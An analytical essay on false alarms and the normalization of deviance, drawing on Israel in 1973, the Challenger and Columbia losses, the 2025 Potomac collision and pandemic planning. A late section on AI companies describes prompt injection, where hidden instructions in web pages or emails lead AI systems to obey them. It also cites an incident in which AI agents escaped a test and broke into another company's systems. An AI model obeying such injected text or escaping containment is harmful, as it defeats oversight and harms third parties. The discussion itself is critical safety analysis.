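The public can hold a false alarm against the person who raised it. This doesn't happen in an ordinary quiet year, because nobody has predicted a disaster for that year.

Suppose a flood forecaster warns a minister 20 times over several years, each time correctly putting the chance of a dangerous flood at 5%. On average, 19 of the 20 warnings will pass without a dangerous flood, and there is a 36% chance that all 20 will. If the minister marks a warning as right when a flood comes and wrong when it doesn't, this excellent forecaster will score about 5%. A rival who always predicts no flood will score about 95%, though his advice is worthless.

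A fairer method is the Brier score, which weather forecasters commonly use. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a flood, 0 for none), so a lower score is better. In the long run the good forecaster averages 0.0475 and the rival 0.05. That margin is narrow, and the rival will still score better over 20 warnings if none of them brings a flood.

Twenty warnings without a flood should lower the minister's estimate of the risk. If she initially thought the true chance was equally likely to be 5% or 0.5%, her confidence in the 5% figure should fall from 50% to about 28%, and her estimate of the risk at the next warning should fall from 2.75% to about 1.8%. If an evacuation costs 10 million dollars and would prevent a billion dollars of harm in a flood, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a flood is above 1%. Her estimate is still above that, so she should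 evacuate the city for the twenty-first time.

Forecasters would help by stating the probability with every warning and explaining beforehand that most warnings will not be followed by a disaster. If a forecaster says that the city will flood when he means that it might, a dry week proves his claim false.

### Do people stop listening?

The evidence for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore warnings after false alarms, is less consistent than the proverb suggests. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether evacuating for Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina, affected how people there responded to Hurricane Fran less than two months later. Dillon reports that Dow and Cutter found no cry-wolf effect and that the earlier evacuation played only a minor role in decisions about Fran.

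This is a useful test because the second warning came so soon, when any annoyance should have been fresh. But it covers only one false alarm, and people could see on the news that Bertha had done damage further up the coast. They might respond differently after twenty unnecessary evacuations under clear skies.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings issued in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in places with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the rate was one standard deviation higher. This is the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it measures deaths and injuries instead of what people say they would do. However, it does not show that people ignored the warnings, and places with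 many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis did not capture.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate people perceived did not correlate with the actual rate in their county. Residents generally overestimated how accurate warnings were. Those who thought false alarms more common were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter. It is hard to see how residents could learn to distrust warnings from a rate they haven't noticed. Yet Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found less protective action where the actual rate was higher, even though perceptions did not match the actual rate in that study either.

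Repeated sirens may make people less responsive without giving them a clear opinion about the sirens' accuracy. The surveys' results may also differ because of their samples and questions. Many false alarms seem likely to have a moderate effect, but one or two probably do little harm. All these studies concern households, which lose a few minutes by sheltering or a few days by leaving. A government that responds to a warning may have to spend millions and explain itself afterwards.

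### Israel in 1973

In 1973 Israel had a small standing army and needed about two days to call up the reservists who made up most of its forces. A call-up was expensive and disrupted the economy, so the government relied on military intelligence to tell it when one was necessary. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, and his senior analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the concept".

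That spring Egypt made military preparations near the Suez Canal. Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official who was secretly passing information to Israel, reported that President Anwar Sadat planned to attack in May. Zeira judged war unlikely. The Israeli army's chief of staff, David Elazar, was more worried and raised its readiness under an alert called Blue-White. No attack came, and the army ended the alert in August.

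By early October Egypt and Syria had massed their forces again. Egypt said it was holding an exercise, and Israeli analysts accepted this. They thought Syria was building up its forces because it feared an Israeli attack, after Israel shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in September. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote two papers suggesting that the exercise might be cover for a war, but his superior did not pass them on. Then the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of both countries. On 5 October Elazar put the standing army on its highest alert, but the government did not call up the reserves, and Zeira still thought war improbable.

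That night Marwan told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. In the morning the government ordered a large call-up of reservists. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two that afternoon, before most of them could reach the front. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

The case for a cry-wolf effect is that Israel's leaders had just paid for an alert that came to nothing. Sadat writes in his memoir that Moshe Dayan, the Israeli defence minister, later said he had not mobilised sooner because earlier Egyptian moves had twice put him to great expense. Sadat is not an ideal witness, because the story makes the earlier moves look like a clever deception.

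Zeira's conduct fits the explanation poorly. He thought war unlikely before the spring alert and still thought so in October, so the alert cannot have given him that opinion. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed persistent faith in the concept. The concept was out of date by October, because Sadat had decided in late 1972 to fight a limited war without waiting for the weapons. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), puts more weight on individuals, especially the certainty of Zeira and a senior analyst and their reluctance to share doubts with the people they advised.

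Marwan's case also fits the cry-wolf account poorly, because Israel's leaders evidently still listened to him after a false alarm. He had predicted a war in May that did not happen, yet the government began a large call-up within hours of his October warning.

The spring alert could still have mattered indirectly. Zeira had been sceptical in the spring, and the quiet summer made him look right. Elazar had acted against Zeira's estimate then, but in October he did not press for a full call-up until the final morning, perhaps because the events of May had made him trust Zeira more. But October also differed from the spring in that the Egyptians had an exercise to explain their movements, and Marwan's clear warning came only on the last night. The concept seems to account for most of the intelligence failure, and the alert may help explain why the people above Zeira accepted his view.

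One uneventful alert should not have changed the Israeli leaders' estimate of the risk of war much. If Elazar had judged the risk as if he had seen five such build-ups and one had led to war, the uneventful spring would have lowered his estimate only from one in five to one in six. Historians disagree about whether Sadat was bluffing in May or meant to attack and then postponed it. If he postponed it, the spring was a near-miss as well as a false alarm, and Israel's leaders had reason to be more worried by October.

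## How organizations come to treat warning signs as normal

Organizations that run dangerous machinery can explain away its faults, much as Israeli analysts in October 1973 watched the Egyptian army mass and accepted the explanation that it was on exercise. These organizations often have years to get used to the explanation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed all seven people on board.

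### The damaged O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters helped to lift the shuttle. NASA's contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each one from stacked steel segments, with two rubber O-rings in every joint to keep the burning gas in, the second a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, because a layer of putty should have kept it away. The original standard therefore allowed no damage to the rings.

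NASA had reason to doubt the joint before any shuttle flew. In 1977 engineers pumped water into a booster case at about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor, and the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in writing, but Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint opened, and reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so a headquarters official signed a waiver in March 1983. Several managers still believed the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

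After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the primary rings by 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight. The damage looked like a rare event until February 1984, when the tenth flight eroded rings in two joints.

This time Thiokol offered a calculation. A jet of gas coming through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted the argument and recorded that erosion was no reason to hold up later launches. The standard had moved from no damage to any damage below 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5%. (Later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.)

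Meanwhile, a safety check was making the damage more common. Before a launch, technicians pumped air into each joint to check the rings for leaks. From 1984 they used a higher pressure on the "field joints", which crews assembled at the launch site. The higher pressure opened holes in the putty that could later let gas reach the rings. According to the Commission's table, field joints showed signs of heat damage on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection, but kept the higher pressure because it was a more reliable test of whether a ring had sealed.

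In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. For the first time, gas got past the primary ring in a field joint and left soot behind it. Thiokol judged that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, a primary ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second ring was damaged but held.

That was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the maximum applied only to rings that had sealed, and that a weak leak check had missed this one. From then on he had the nozzle joints tested at the higher pressure. He placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him whether a calculation that had failed for the nozzle joint shouldn't have made him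 suspicious of the one for the field joints. Mulloy answered with the explanation about the leak check.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol already had some evidence, from tests the year before, that its rubber sealing rings recovered their shape more slowly in the cold. At 100°F, a ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap it sealed widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

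Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. Their managers asked for a break in the call, overruled them and recommended a launch. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, decided not to pass the engineers' concern to the next level. The officials who approved the launch therefore did not know about it, and they also did not know about the recent history of O-ring damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

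People on the call discussed whether cold had caused the earlier damage, but they compared only the flights with damage, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. When the undamaged flights are included, field joints were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest.

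The pattern was harder to see beforehand than this suggests. If nozzle joints are included, half of the twenty warmer flights had some damage, and the same coincidence would happen about one time in eleven. The tests on cold rubber were better evidence, and Thiokol's engineers had the results that night. But the engineers couldn't say at what temperature a joint would fail. They were also asking NASA to treat a condition as dangerous after they and NASA had accepted it, flight after flight, for two years.

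### What the safe flights could show

The shuttle's 24 safe flights were compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. The seven flights with damaged field joints were even less reassuring. The joints held every time, but that record was compatible with a failure chance of up to 35% once a joint was damaged.

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely they thought it was that a shuttle would be lost. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

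Managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 for the main engines alone. Engineers at Marshall put it at 1 in 300, engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, so engineers also disagreed with each other.

The flights could hardly settle it. Someone who began by giving even odds to 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after 24 safe flights. The loss of Challenger on the 25th would have moved the same person to nearly 800 to 1 in the engineers' favour. (The shuttle went on to fly 135 times in all, and two were lost.)

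NASA had a longer record to consult. A range safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that special care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA's officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew. They also said that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which seems to be what they needed to be true.

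Feynman also objected to officials taking reassurance from the limited depth of the damage. The erosion was a third of the ring's radius deep, and in a test a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. He compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the engineers designed the beam not to crack at all. Nor did anyone understand why erosion was worse on some flights than on others, so no one could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

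### Mistake or gamble

The Commission thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk "because they 'got away with it last time'". To many readers this suggested managers who knew the danger and took a chance. Vaughan started out with the same view. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the case had looked like one of "amoral, calculating managers". That description is close to a standard model of corporate crime. Vaughan explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that, under this model, people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose by it.

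Vaughan changed her mind about a year into her research. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she checked three of the supposed rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that people had followed the rules. A waiver, for instance, was a signed document that recorded an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA had a written procedure for accepting the risks that remained after engineers had done what they could.

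In more than 122,000 pages of archived NASA documents, she repeatedly found the same sequence of decisions about the O-rings. Engineers found damage and treated it as a possible sign of danger, then analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew and came back, and the decision became a precedent. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and the engineers who opposed the launch in 1986 had drawn up the charts that supported the earlier decisions.

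Vaughan denies that anyone knowingly gambled, and attributes the sequence to the conditions in which people worked, including pressure to produce. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budget, and the agency justified itself by flying often. People took it for granted that safety had to compete with cost and schedule. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints, because without parachutes NASA lost the boosters, which was expensive, while the eroded rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

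Another condition was what she calls structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides anything. Reviewers at each level passed a shorter summary to the level above. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing to the shuttle projects office at Marshall included a warning that low temperatures made leaks more likely. The top level received a single chart that did not mention temperature. An official who read only that chart would have concluded that the risk was acceptable, just as the minister's successor would conclude from the files that the dam had performed adequately.

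Following the rules could also make people feel safer than they were. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo asking for the O-ring problem to be closed in the tracking system, although he was on the team still trying to solve it. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Someone at Marshall marked the problem closed five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

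Vaughan makes a strong case that managers did not knowingly gamble. Managers who were hiding a danger would not have ordered a full history of O-ring damage, as Mulloy did in January 1985. But she plays down the warnings too much. She argues that when Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote of "catastrophe" in July 1985, he was using a routine NASA term for a class of failure. The same memo speaks of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and the launch pad with it, which isn't routine language. That October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report "HELP!" Ebeling told other engineers that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, though he admitted that he had not told the right people.

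Her point about waivers is also only partly right. Marshall's rule kept a constraint in force until the problem was solved or there was good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Nozzle rings showed heat damage on five of the six flights after the constraint was imposed, although the Commission lists no further damage to a second ring. Mulloy formally complied with the rule, but it is doubtful that he met its purpose.

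Vaughan's disagreement with Feynman rests partly on a misunderstanding. He compared the O-ring decisions to Russian roulette, and she replies that nobody was playing it, because people sincerely believed in their analysis. But his point was that a safe flight with damaged rings is poor evidence that the next one will be safe, which is true however sincere people are. He allowed that the managers might have believed their own risk estimate, and Vaughan accepts that the safe return of earlier flights helped persuade everyone that the risk was acceptable.

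### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint after the accident and flew 87 more missions without losing a shuttle. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

The history of the foam resembled that of the O-rings. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, yet foam had come off since the first flight, and managers had begun to treat the dents it made as something to repair between missions. In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster, and NASA flew again before it had finished investigating the cause. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request.

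The official investigation of the Columbia accident concluded that NASA had not corrected the organizational failings behind the loss of Challenger. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, describes a culture that lasted from one accident to the other, in which people gradually came to treat first O-ring damage and then foam strikes as normal. According to the same history, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter on this culture in the investigators' report, so the chapter is not an independent test of her theory. But the main facts about the foam don't depend on her interpretation, and they fit the theory well.

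NASA learned about the part that failed on Challenger, since no booster joint destroyed another shuttle, but it learned much less about how it judged other anomalies. Airlines seem to learn in the same narrow way, mostly from near-misses of a kind that has already caused accidents. The 87 safe flights between the Challenger and Columbia accidents were also weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, because they were compatible with a risk of up to about 3.4% per flight.

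After the Columbia disaster, Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Edward Rogers, a NASA manager, used the agency's anomaly reports to study its safety climate. Their study linked better recognition of near-misses to leaders who stressed safety and a project's importance. It is useful because it compares projects within one organization, most of which did not end in disaster. But important projects may be more complicated and have more go wrong, so some of the extra reports could reflect extra faults rather than better recognition.

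Better reporting would also have solved only part of the O-ring problem. It might have helped in 1981, when the first erosion never got a number in Marshall's tracking system. But from 1984 on, engineers reported the damage, measured it and discussed it at length, and still drew the wrong conclusion.

### Anomalies that never ended in disaster

Investigators rarely look closely at an organization's tolerance of anomalies until after a disaster. Vaughan counts about 60,000 component parts on the shuttle, more than 700 of which were in the same hazard category as the booster joints. NASA had accepted flaws in many of them. If most of those flaws never hurt anyone, the habit of accepting flaws cannot by itself explain why Challenger was lost, and it would be a poor predictor of the next accident.

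Feynman partly answered this objection by also examining parts that had not failed. He found that standards had slackened in the same way for the main engines. At first, NASA certified an engine for a given running time only if two others had run for twice as long without failure. When turbine blades were found to have cracked after 1,375 seconds, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. Yet it never lost a shuttle to a main-engine failure. Either the slackening was less dangerous than it looked, or later improvements to the engines made up for it, or NASA was lucky.

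The shuttle's software group was different, and Feynman saw no sign there of people gradually fooling themselves. Programmers handed their finished work to a separate team, which looked for faults as a demanding customer would. If the team found an error, the programmers treated it almost as seriously as an error in flight and traced its origin. Only about six errors got as far as this stage. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests as unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history, using the clean record that the tests had helped produce as an argument against them.

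A related objection is that every complex machine has anomalies, and an operator who stopped for all of them would never run it. Vaughan would agree, since NASA's procedure for accepting risk existed for that reason. The term "normalization of deviance" is useful only if people can tell reasonable tolerance from dangerous tolerance without knowing the outcome.

NASA set its limit on O-ring damage after the damage appeared, and left a margin of only about 5% between that limit and the damage at which a ring had still sealed in a test. Nobody could say why erosion varied. When a ring's erosion far exceeded the predicted maximum, managers amended the explanation and kept flying. All of this was visible in the summer of 1985. Someone could check for the same problems at the minister's dam, which has had harmless seepage for years, by asking the staff whether they know where the water comes from,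 whether they decided how much seepage was too much before or after they measured it, and what they did the last time it exceeded that amount.

### A popular term and thin evidence

As the term has spread, people have also applied it to plain rule-breaking. *The normalization of risk*, a trade article in The Safety Mag, uses it for a worker who skips a procedure, comes to no harm and skips it again. Such workers do learn from the outcome much as NASA did, but the engineers Vaughan studied there completed their procedures. A supervisor can deal with skipped steps by enforcing the rules, whereas enforcement would not have prevented NASA's waivers, because they already followed the rules.

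The broadest review of the evidence, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), covers thirty-three studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. It connects normalization with factors including production pressure, an organization's culture and a lack of bad consequences. In the preprint, Sedlar and colleagues base the idea on people repeatedly departing from standard procedure without harm, which is broader than Vaughan's meaning and includes workers who skip steps.

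The review shows that researchers in several industries have found the idea useful, but not how often normalization happens or how much it adds to the chance of an accident. Finding that out would require following organizations that tolerate anomalies and similar ones that don't, and counting the accidents in both. Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary, describe the research so far as "segmented", and hope the framework will guide work with primary data. Their research group at the University of Aberdeen says there is still little comprehensive research on how and why normalization develops in the energy industry.

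### AI companies

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to companies that build products on language models. He was concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI system that reads the text obeys them. Willison (2025) quotes his argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that companies let such systems take consequential actions based on untrusted text, find that it usually goes well, and then relax their checks or drop human review. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

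His example has a clear standard to depart from, which many applications of the term lack. Security engineers have long held that a program should not act on untrusted input without checking it. A record without incidents is also weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle, because attackers, unlike rubber rings, may wait until a product controls something worth stealing. Willison himself explains the term as "ignoring safety protocols", which is the looser sense.

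*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a longer argument about the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It takes four mechanisms from the literature, illustrates them with Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and looks for each one in AI development.

| Mechanism | Earlier case | What Barkett and colleagues see in AI development |
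|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like delay |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles that came back with eroded O-rings | When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, it becomes harder to argue for stricter standards for the next |
| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island who could not tell what the reactor was doing | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
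| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees who did much of the regulator's certification work | Companies define, carry out and enforce their own safety tests |

If they are right, a company could complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards disaster, as NASA did. Officials who rely on the company's own reports would then be like NASA's top managers, who saw that each review had taken place.

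The evidence for the four mechanisms is uneven. Anyone can see that the companies compete and write most of their own safety rules. The claim about structural secrecy rests largely on public statements by researchers who resigned and said their employer put products first. They were well placed to know, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff. Barkett and colleagues also point to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows a failure of containment, but calling it normalization would require knowing how the company had treated earlier warnings.

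The word "deviance" is also hard to apply to AI development. NASA had said that gas should not touch the rings, so everyone could see when the agency departed from that standard. AI companies have few settled standards to depart from, and as Barkett and colleagues remark, common practice in the industry becomes the baseline. The nearest equivalent to NASA's standard is probably what each company has promised in its published safety policy.

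Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them so well. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also concede that the resignations and the repeated rewriting of safety policies fit two explanations equally well. The companies may be lowering their standards because nothing terrible has happened, or they may be learning and dropping rules that turned out to be useless.

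One proposed test for distinguishing learning from drift is to collect successive versions of the companies' safety policies and code each change as stricter or more permissive. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety information, and limits on dangerous capabilities should become more precise or stronger. If they are drifting, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the language should become more permissive over time.

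The proposal is sensible, and much of the material is already public, but timing alone may not show why a company made a revision. If rivals release an important model every month, almost any revision will come within a few weeks of a release, whatever its cause. A rival's release can also provide new information about safety, since it shows what such models can do. Researchers would probably learn more from the reasons given for each change. When a company relaxes a limit, they could ask whether it had evidence that the limit was wrong or relaxed it only because one of its models was about to exceed it.

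## Whether governments discount catastrophes after close calls and quiet periods

An experimenter can give two groups of people the same odds and vary only the history they hear, but nobody can do that with governments. Officials who neglect a danger after a close call or a run of quiet years may have taken comfort from that history, or they may have lacked money, never seen the relevant figures or expected no credit for acting. Cases from aviation, public health, nuclear weapons and banking can only partly separate these explanations.

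### Helicopters near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter hit a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, which the Federal Aviation Administration had charted along the east bank of the Potomac. The jet had to cross that route to reach runway 33. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter over the shoreline at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. In the 13 months before the accident, about half of the helicopters on that stretch of the route exceeded the height limit at least once.

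Radar had recorded a great many encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| Period | How close the aircraft came | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to December 2024 | Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| October 2021 to December 2024 | Within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 |
| October 2021 to December 2024 | Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
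| January 2018 to February 2025 | Within 1,000 feet (Routes 1 and 4 only) | 4,067 |
| January 2018 to February 2025 | Within 500 feet (Routes 1 and 4 only) | 348 |

The first row includes the second and third. Its 15,214 encounters equal 1.6% of the airport's commercial takeoffs and landings in that period. Most were probably not near-misses. In clear weather, controllers could let a helicopter pilot who had a jet in sight keep clear of it by eye, and the counts don't show when a pilot was doing so. The 85 encounters, about two a month, are more worrying.

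None of these encounters before the accident ended in a collision, and no airliner had hit a helicopter on the routes since the FAA first charted them in 1986. But 39 years without a collision could still occur with a yearly collision risk of up to about 7%, even if traffic had stayed the same.

The record did not reassure the controllers in the airport's tower. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided near the site of the 2025 accident, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. Members recalled no formal reply, though one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. About a decade later, the group asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them at that same place. The FAA's chart office refused because it used the term only for places on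 the ground.

More senior FAA officials had data that made the airport look safer than it was. An automated system flagged 874 encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers largely checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Pilots who were avoiding other aircraft by sight had no minimum distance to keep, so even a very close pass could be within the rules.

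Another measure was how often airliners' collision-avoidance systems instructed pilots to climb or descend. Near Reagan National this happened 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the systems give no such instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so the figures did not cover the most dangerous place, where jets bound for runway 33 crossed Route 4 well below that height.

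Army pilots' records were misleading in a different way. One pilot had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights. Each time he did, the tower told him to wait until the jet had passed, so his clean record was partly due to the controllers. It had "never even crossed his mind" that the route and the runway traffic might conflict. The NTSB also applies Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, to helicopter crews' habit of asking to keep clear of a jet by eye before they had spotted it.

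The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say* reports the investigators' view that controllers had probably become desensitized to the number of near-misses. It is less clear that the close calls reassured the senior officials who could have moved the route. Many of them may never have looked at the data, and officials who haven't heard of a near-miss can't mistake it for a success. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the safety board, said of the FAA in KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026) that "the data was in their own systems", but the FAA did not use some of its radar data to track close encounters until after the accident.

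Poor communication also explains part of the failure. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* stresses how little data the FAA and the Army shared. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the safety board that helicopter operators did not know they had been setting off airliners' alarms. The Army's own system held no reports of near-misses in the area. Pressure to handle more flights also mattered. In 2023 the regional control centre asked for fewer arrivals, and its manager said the request went no higher because it was "too political".

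Hindsight is also a problem. Investigators examined this airport because 67 people had died there, and without a standard definition of "too close" they could not say whether its record was worse than those of other busy airports. The working group's proposals are better evidence of neglect than the counts, because they show that controllers had identified the location and the danger more than a decade in advance.

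After the accident, the FAA took about six weeks to remove that section of Route 4 from its charts. It has been slower to act on the wider lessons. In *NTSB*, an article for the aviation site AVweb, Ryan (2026) reports that the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable. In August 2026, Skores (2026) described another close call between an airliner and a helicopter, this time the president's, in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter*.

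### Pandemics that turned out mild or stayed away

In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared the first influenza pandemic in four decades. British planners prepared for as many as 65,000 deaths, and 457 people died. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used about 6 million. In 2010 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason.

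Officials could also have seen the 2009 pandemic as a near-miss. The virus spread to most of the world within months, and no large country kept it out for long. By luck, it killed only a small share of the people it infected. That record should have made officials more worried about the next virus.

Some governments prepared less after the 2009 flu pandemic, but it is hard to say how far the pandemic was the reason. France had about a billion surgical masks in its state stockpile in 2009 and 117 million in early 2020. The drop could suggest that the government felt foolish about its earlier spending, as Israel's leaders may have after their alert in the spring of 1973, but France still had more than 700 million masks in 2017. It got rid of most of them after tests in 2018 found that they no longer met the standard, and officials ordered only about 100 million replacements. By then France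 had also decided that employers should buy much of their own protective equipment. European Union members had competed with each other for vaccines in 2009, and they responded by setting up a system in 2014 for buying them together.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the government had planned for the wrong pandemic. The official strategy dated from 2011, dealt only with influenza, and concentrated on coping with a disease that had already spread. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world, a belief the Inquiry called dangerously mistaken.

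British officials ranked a flu pandemic among the gravest dangers in the national risk register throughout the decade. For other new infectious diseases, they expected in the 2017 register that several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die. That estimate fits Britain's experience quite well. SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed nearly 800 people worldwide in 2003, but Britain had only four cases and no deaths, and MERS had also barely reached the country. The planners seem to have based their estimate on the last few outbreaks, which is a poor method when one outbreak can be thousands of times larger than another.

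The Inquiry also blamed confusing divisions of responsibility between departments, advisers who thought too much alike, and the transfer of staff to prepare for a no-deal exit from the European Union. Any of these could have weakened the plans whether or not the quiet years had reassured anyone.

If experience matters, places hit by SARS or MERS should have done better in 2020, and several did. Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics after SARS, and on 31 December 2019 it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan. MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. The country then changed its law to allow emergency approval of new tests, and it approved one for Covid-19 in early February 2020. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded 7 deaths from Covid-19 and South Korea about 900, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain.

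The comparison is less convincing when it includes other places. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, nearly all of them around Toronto. Ontario then stockpiled tens of millions of protective masks, let most of them expire, and recorded more than 4,000 Covid-19 deaths in 2020. China suffered more SARS deaths than anywhere else and built a national system for reporting outbreaks, but in the first days of 2020 police in Wuhan still reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the outbreak. New Zealand had escaped SARS almost entirely and recorded 25 Covid-19 deaths in 2020.

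Taiwan and South Korea also differ from Britain in ways that have little to do with memory, such as how closely they watch events in China and how readily people wear masks. Experience probably helped where governments used it to pass laws and set up institutions soon after the outbreak. Ontario's experience suggests that a stockpile lasts only if somebody keeps paying for it.

Knowing about the psychology of risk is not much protection either. Cass Sunstein had introduced the term "probability neglect" and had reviewed regulations for President Obama. On 28 February 2020 he wrote for Bloomberg that nobody yet knew how large a threat the new virus was, but that many people in North America and Europe were more frightened than their own risk justified. He named probability neglect as a reason. At that point the United States had about 60 confirmed cases and no known deaths.

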